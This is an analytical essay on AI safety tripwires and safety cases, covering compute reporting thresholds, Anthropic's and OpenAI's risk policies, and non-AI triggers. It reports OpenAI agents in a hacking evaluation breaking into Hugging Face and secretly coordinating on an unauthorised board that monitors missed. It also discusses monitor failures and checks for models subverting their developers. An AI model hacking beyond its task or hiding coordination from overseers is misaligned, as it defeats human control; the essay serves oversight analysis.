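The United States set a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the government to require companies to report when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report their security measures and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

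This trigger may have fired even though no model released during those 15 months was publicly known to have crossed the higher line, because the duty to report began with plans for training. xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after the revocation, and Epoch AI estimated that its training took several times 10^26 operations. Elon Musk had said in early January that the main stage of training was complete. If the estimate is right, the trigger should have fired while the order was in force.

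The public record doesn't show whether this trigger ever fired. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used its legal powers to compel developers to report, but no company's report under the order appears to be public. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting that September but never finalised it. "Never fired" may therefore be wrong, and outsiders don't know the trigger's historical firing rate.

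Companies had good reasons to keep the contents of such reports secret. The government could still have published how many it received each quarter, without naming the companies, so that people could judge whether the threshold was sensible.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, which was a tripwire in the strict sense. There is no public record that Anthropic ever invoked this promise, and the company dropped it in February 2026.

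Anthropic probably came closest to pausing in May 2025, when it treated Opus 4 as though the model had reached the threshold. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready when it released the model, so there was no reason to pause. A supporter of the policy could count this as a success. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and the threat of a pause has worked if it makes a company prepare in time, even if no pause ever happens.

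The more sceptical explanation is that the company decided for itself whether both conditions were met. As the tests became less informative, it could have kept judging that its models were just below the next threshold. The record fits both explanations, because a tripwire would not fire if it worked as a deterrent or if its owner were never willing to trigger it.

The commitment would have become much more demanding at higher levels. Anthropic had left most of the safeguards for those levels undefined, and said in February that the ones it had described might be impossible to achieve without help from other companies and governments. A model at one of those levels could have forced a pause of unknown length. Anthropic said it could have defined the safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it restructured the policy before its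 models reached those levels.

The main fault was therefore in the response. Better tests would not have helped if the company was unwilling to stop for years while its competitors continued.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A trigger based on a model's behaviour can fail within hours, unlike one based on its capabilities. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

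OpenAI therefore took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. The dates alone do not show why. OpenAI may have had no alert for this kind of behaviour, or it may have had one that did not fire. Either would be a fault in the detector. An alert may also have fired without anyone reading or understanding it, which would be a fault in the response.

METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. If a monitor had been reading that board and had flagged one item in 10,000, it would have produced about seven alerts. If the flags were independent, the chance of no alerts would be about 0.1%, so a slightly insensitive monitor is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that no monitor covered the board, that the monitor could not detect this sort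 of message, or that alerts did not reach someone who could act on them.

OpenAI's new monitoring flagged the September incident within minutes, but the July attack was different, so this does not prove that the monitoring would have caught it.

### OpenAI's finding about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

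OpenAI also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the alarm, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, so by the company's own judgement the alarm was correct.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a trigger working as its designers intended. OpenAI acted on a possibility, stopped the work that lacked adequate controls, and resumed it after strengthening them. The written threshold didn't specify a test score, so the result depended on people being willing to say they were unsure.

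It is hard to know how much the threshold contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work. The company had discovered only 18 days earlier that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, and it might have paused the work even without a threshold.

### China's circuit breaker

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a tripwire that stops stock trading when prices move too far. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

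On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. Soon after trading resumed, the loss reached 7%. The same thing happened on 7 January, the fourth trading day, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

One fault was the level of the thresholds. The index had closed more than 7% down on several days in 2015, so testing the rule on the previous year's prices would have shown that it would fire fairly often. The two thresholds were also very close together. In the United States, the first halt comes after a 7% fall and the next after 13%, which leaves more room for prices to settle.

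But the old prices could not have shown that the rule would fire twice in four days, because investors were then trading without a circuit breaker. Once the index had fallen 5%, investors knew that another two points would halt trading until the next day, so they had a reason to sell at once. Their selling pushed the index towards the 7% threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. How much of the fall it caused is unclear because Chinese shares were already under pressure, but the speed of the second fall on both days is what the theory predicts.

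Testing any trigger on past data assumes that the trigger won't change how people behave. An AI developer that expects a halt at a certain level might rush through its most valuable training runs before the next test. A rule that looked harmless when tested on past models could then cause the haste it was meant to prevent.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The opposite problem arose with bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met certain conditions, and that money would go to poor countries to fight the disease. Together with similar contracts, the bonds provided up to $425 million of insurance.

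The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people before it ended in June 2020. For Ebola, the insurance could pay only if the disease had killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country. The outbreak far exceeded the first threshold, but only a handful of people died in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate cash fund provided about $60 million.

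COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. The outbreak had to have lasted at least 12 weeks, so no payment was possible before late March 2020. Cases also had to be growing fast enough in the poorer countries that the insurance covered. The firm that checked the conditions confirmed on 17 April that the outbreak met them, five weeks after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The insurance then paid about $196 million.

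The detector worked in both cases, since the deaths were counted and the rule was applied as written. The problem was that the rule required so many conditions at once. Any unmet condition could block the payment, and the growth and duration requirements delayed it even when the emergency was real.

The conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks, which made the insurance less expensive. But the insurance's main value was supposed to be speed, and money that arrives after a disease has spread around the world can't do what it could have done in January.

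### The record as a whole

The table lists the main fault in each case. Some cases have more than one fault, and in two of them there is too little public evidence to tell.

| Trigger | What happened | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quick biology tests | Recent models pass most of them | Indicator |
| Anthropic's virology protocol trial | Silent, but the old line would have fired on Mythos Preview | Line changed between readings |
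| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Fired because the company could not rule out the danger | None evident |
| Anthropic's biology filters on contractor chats | Could not fire for eleven months | Detector |
| Anthropic's automated research tests | Recent models pass most of them | Indicator |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | A few positive answers, but no clear alarm | Indicator, and no line set in advance |
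| EU presumption at 10^25 operations | Fires on nearly every frontier model | Line, if its purpose is to find dangerous models |
| US reporting at 10^26 operations | No company's report is known to be public | Unknown |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No known use before its removal | Response |
| OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack | Nobody stopped the agents in time | Unknown: detector or response |
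| OpenAI's Critical threshold for Astra | Fired, and OpenAI paused some work | None evident |
| China's circuit breaker | Fired on two of its first four trading days | Line, and a response that changed behaviour |
| World Bank's pandemic bonds | Silent for Ebola and late for COVID-19 | Too many conditions at once |

Only two of the 13 triggers have no evident fault, but we can't conclude that most triggers fail, because these cases are known because something went wrong or the alarm was dramatic. Suppose 10 of 100 triggers fail and the other 90 stay silent because nothing dangerous has happened. If people write about every failure but only one in 20 of the correct silences, about 69% of the published cases will be failures, even though only 10% of all triggers failed.

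Selection can also hide failures. Anthropic's filter gap is on this list only because the company found and disclosed it. A filter that is still disconnected would look like one of the 90 successes. Estimating a real failure rate would require a list of triggers made when developers adopted them, and tests of the triggers that never fired as well as those that were publicly reported.

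## Fixed triggers against case-by-case judgement

Anthropic responded to its experience with fixed triggers by relying on them less. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, puts more weight on written arguments about a model's overall risk. Whether other developers should do the same depends on how well the usual argument for fixed triggers holds up:

1. Under commercial pressure, people who judge each case as it comes lean towards continuing.
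2. A line that they wrote down earlier resists this pressure.
3. Outsiders can check whether a result has crossed a written line.
4. Fixed triggers therefore make a halt more likely when one is needed.

### How far pressure bends judgement

Companies sometimes put speed ahead of safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a California lawsuit that makes a similar accusation against OpenAI. The state alleges, but has not proven, that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

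But developers have also held work back without being triggered by a score. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September followed an incident. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article otherwise hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

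Pressure therefore makes continuing more likely but not certain, and a fixed line also leads to errors. The 100-question biology test from earlier can be used to compare a reviewer's judgement with a fixed line. If one model in ten is dangerous and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best fixed line is 46. Suppose a reviewer also has a second, independent source of evidence that is as accurate as the test, such as scores from experts who have worked with the model. The reviewer averages the two scores, for which the best line is 48. But under commercial pressure, the reviewer lowers the average by a few points before comparing it with the line.

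| How the developer decides | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Total cost per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 46, one test | 27% | 92% | about 408 |
| Judgement, no marking down | 13% | 96% | about 206 |
| Judgement, marked down 5 points | 3% | 84% | about 352 |
| Judgement, marked down 10 points | 0.5% | 61% | about 783 |

Case-by-case judgement uses more information than a fixed trigger, so it works better unless the reviewer marks the evidence down by more than about six points. Nobody seems to have measured this bias at an AI company, so people who disagree about fixed triggers are partly disagreeing about how large it is. A developer could estimate it by having its own reviewers and outsiders with no stake in the release score the same evidence, then comparing the scores.

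### Whether a written line stays put

Anthropic says its policy acted as an internal "forcing function" for the safeguards it adopted in May 2025. But those safeguards were manageable, and the company dropped its promise to pause before a much more demanding response was required.

Critics concluded that the promise had never bound the company. They thought the most important condition was unwritten: Anthropic's leaders also had to think a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. Some said Anthropic employees had assured them the policy was a firm commitment, and that people had chosen jobs because of it.

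Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the revision. He said he had always seen the original as a first version, and that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically. He also pointed out that he had discussed escape clauses in his writing on if-then commitments. His 2024 primer suggests that a developer might stop keeping its commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building more capable models. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

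Unlike the later removal of a promise, an escape clause written in advance is part of the trigger, and outsiders can examine whether a rival has met the clause's terms. Karnofsky's reply is therefore a good defence of his primer but a weaker defence of Anthropic, whose critics had read the original policy as unconditional. Writing the promise down still had some effect, because Anthropic had to announce that it was dropping the promise and explain why. It could have avoided both by always deciding in private.

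### What outsiders can check

If a developer publishes its test, threshold and score, anyone can see whether the model crossed the threshold. Most thresholds are described in words, though, and Anthropic found that its own staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. It uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where a model has clearly approached a threshold but the evidence doesn't settle whether it has passed it.

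Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity internally by adding safeguards as a precaution, but it caused a larger problem outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would let it show its evidence to governments and rivals and persuade them to act too. Its own uncertainty made that case weak. Ambiguity therefore makes thresholds less useful as a public alarm than as an internal rule, provided that the company resolves doubts in favour of caution.

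### The case against fixed lines

Models change faster than policies. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that many of the concerns in OpenAI's framework were theoretical when the company wrote it. A defender of fixed triggers can reply that scheduled revisions would keep them current, and that a developer could report results against both the old and new triggers for a while.

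A fixed threshold on a noisy test also gives arbitrary results. Suppose two models would each pass half of all possible tasks, and the threshold is 15 passes on a 30-task test. There is a 49% chance that one model triggers a halt and the other doesn't. But case-by-case judgement doesn't remove the noise. Two reviewers may disagree just as often about the same model, and nobody will notice unless both review it.

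The incentives are harder to fix. If crossing a line leads to an expensive response, the developer has a reason to interpret the result as below it. Karnofsky acknowledged that the old policy had created bad incentives, because Anthropic's staff knew what declaring a model over the line would require. To show how demanding the higher levels could be, Anthropic cites a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

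Critics reply that a rule doesn't constrain a company if it never requires the company to give anything up. Without a fixed threshold, companies would still have an incentive to understate risk. A company that would have disputed a test score can instead write an optimistic risk assessment, and the optimism may be harder to spot.

The total risk may not fall when one developer halts. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of two less careful rivals has a 3% chance, for a total of about 7%. If the careful developer halts and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. If the rivals take over its customers and staff, and this raises each rival's risk by more than a sixth, the total rises above 7%. If the rivals instead respond to the halt by cutting their own risk by a third, the total falls to about 4%.

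Karnofsky emphasised that political support for slowing AI down was much weaker than he had hoped, and worried that asking for too much could backfire. Critics answered that political support depends partly on what leading developers say in public. They argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon a useful commitment, the company should have said so loudly and asked governments to step in.

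### Permission that needs an argument

The main alternative to a fixed trigger is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to foresee.

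Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to resist commercial pressure.

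OpenAI's post of 18 November on managing frontier risk divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal use and external release, and the argument for safety changes at each stage. During research, that argument rests largely on containment, since the training environment has no live internet connection. Employees can later give the model access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, and OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment, safeguards and real-time monitoring, as IT之家 reports. OpenAI accepts that requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training slows its releases.

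Anthropic's version is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report explains what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, then rates the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside experts without major conflicts of interest must see the report with few or no redactions and publish a review, but they can't withhold permission. Anthropic's August report raised one of its ratings from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The announcement of version 3.0 does not require a halt at either rating.

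OpenAI has also let outsiders examine parts of its argument. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
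- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The strength of the safety case depends on whether it needs all four of these claims or just one. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the case has a 66% chance of holding when it needs all four, and a 99.99% chance when any one is enough. A good safety case should therefore state which claims back each other up and which ones the whole argument depends on.

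Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

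### The reviewer's hidden threshold

With a tripwire, work continues unless something fires, so a disconnected monitor looks the same as one that has found no danger. If permission requires positive evidence of safety, a silent monitor is not enough by itself. In the earlier example, where the monitor had a 50% chance of being disconnected, the probability of danger was still 12% after ten silent readings. It was 2.5% after a single silent reading if the monitor had first caught a planted case. A reviewer who approves work only when this probability is below 5% would therefore approve it only when the monitor had passed that test.

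OpenAI took this approach during its August pause, when it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards before starting the largest one.

The 5% in the example is also a threshold, but it applies to a reviewer's opinion instead of a test score, and most reviewers would never write it down. Like any threshold, it has error rates, because a reviewer will sometimes approve unsafe work or refuse safe work. Suppose one reviewer approves 30% of unsafe runs and refuses 10% of safe ones. The table shows what happens if three such reviewers each have a veto, or if the developer can submit a refused case up to three times. It assumes that verdicts are independent and that the run doesn't change between submissions.

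| Review process | Unsafe runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one submission | 30% | 10% |
| Three reviewers with vetoes, one submission | 2.7% | 27% |
| One reviewer, up to three submissions | 66% | 0.1% |
| Three reviewers with vetoes, up to three submissions | 8% | 2% |

Three managers who read the same document and trust the same flawed test will make the same mistake. Vetoes could therefore be less effective than they look here, and the approval rate for unsafe runs could stay near 30%. Resubmission is sensible if the developer has fixed a real problem but dangerous if only the wording has improved, so reviewers should ask what has changed in the model or its safeguards.

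A developer can estimate a reviewer's error rates the same way as a monitor's. It could insert a serious flaw, such as a test whose detection rate nobody measured, into a sound safety case and count how many reviewers approve the case. Without such a check, expert approval is no more informative than the absence of an alarm.

### Designs in between

A developer can combine fixed triggers with judgement by setting one score that triggers a review and a higher score that triggers a halt. On the biology test, a review line at 46 would send 27% of harmless models to reviewers, while a halt line at 61 would automatically stop only 2% of them. About 92% of dangerous models would get at least a review. But the reviewers would need to be good, because half of the dangerous models that reach them would score below the halt line.

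OpenAI already uses a graded response, though its thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal advisory group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

A developer can also set the threshold for resuming lower than the threshold for stopping, as a household thermostat does to avoid switching on and off constantly. Suppose a developer repeatedly tests a model on 30 tasks, and the model's true pass rate is 50%. With a single threshold of 50% for both stopping and resuming, the developer will reverse its decision after about half of the tests. If it stops at 18 or more passes and resumes at 12 or fewer, it will reverse its decision after about 18% of the tests.

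This works best for indicators that can fall, such as how often a monitor catches suspicious behaviour. A model's hacking ability won't usually decline while the developer waits, so stronger safeguards are a better condition for resuming than a lower capability score.

An automatic halt with a later review takes the first decision away from people under pressure. OpenAI has an automatic stop for models that reach the internet during training, and in its September guidelines it also called for a run to pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Its new "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch, but somebody still has to give the order.

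Finally, developers could be required to get outside approval before changing a threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a hypothetical government-backed project. Work would halt at set risk thresholds, each new stage would need a safety case, and Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block major decisions.

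| Design | Use by frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Lower line for review, higher line for a halt | In use at OpenAI, with verbal lines |
| Lower line for resuming than for stopping | No well-known example |
| Automatic halt, review afterwards | In use at OpenAI for internet access during training |
| Outside approval for changing a threshold | Proposed only |

Of these designs, only outside approval would directly stop a company from changing a threshold it finds inconvenient, but it would also make a bad threshold slower to correct.

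### The pacing proposals of November 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow improvements in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still regards a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

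One of the speed limits would be a simple fixed trigger. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a version in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt.

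The rule fires on every new frontier model, so it doesn't depend on a test for danger. If such models arrive every two months, a 14-day wait covers about a quarter of the interval, while 60 to 90 days would cover all of it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. The objection is fair because much research on controlling models also makes them more useful.

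Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this and then stop. The promise includes a response but no indicator to trigger it, so it depends entirely on judgement. thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that any specification could prevent a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic already writes one document for California's law and keeps its own separate policy.

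Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

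This combines a fixed trigger with a safety case. A number determines when the developer must make its argument, and people decide whether the argument is good enough. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will always take some judgement.

Their preferred number is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. To calculate it, a tester looks at the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next in a text:

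perplexity = e^(average of −ln(probability))

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely text fragments. The result depends on how the model divides up text. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-word passage, with −ln(probability) equal to 1,950. One splits the passage into 1,300 fragments and gets a perplexity of 4.5, while the other splits it into 1,600 and gets 3.4. Averaging −ln(probability) per character would correct this, but developers would still have to agree on the text and ensure that no model had trained on it.

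Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. For now, a perplexity threshold would therefore lack the main advantage of a numerical line. Publishing the figures is still useful, because other developers can't agree on a common measure without seeing how it behaves.

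### Anthropic's delayed training run

In his second essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had "recently decided" that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay.

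On this account, the delay followed a judgement rather than a preset trigger. Amodei cites no threshold that a model had crossed, and the higher standard was itself a recent decision. The dates support this reading. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the company stated that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's planned response to meeting that threshold also doesn't include a halt.

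Anthropic delayed the start of a run until it could meet a new standard, rather than interrupting one already in progress. This is closer to the logic of a safety case.

The delay counts against the idea that commercial pressure always wins. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Tech Trenches gives the delay less weight, because Anthropic kept releasing products during it and its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay. The newsletter acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

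Tech Trenches' stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the work is good enough to resume. It believes that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic could answer part of the objection by publishing, before the January run begins, the standard that the run must meet. Outside evaluators could then check whether the delay ended for the reason Anthropic gave, though nobody can now check how it started.
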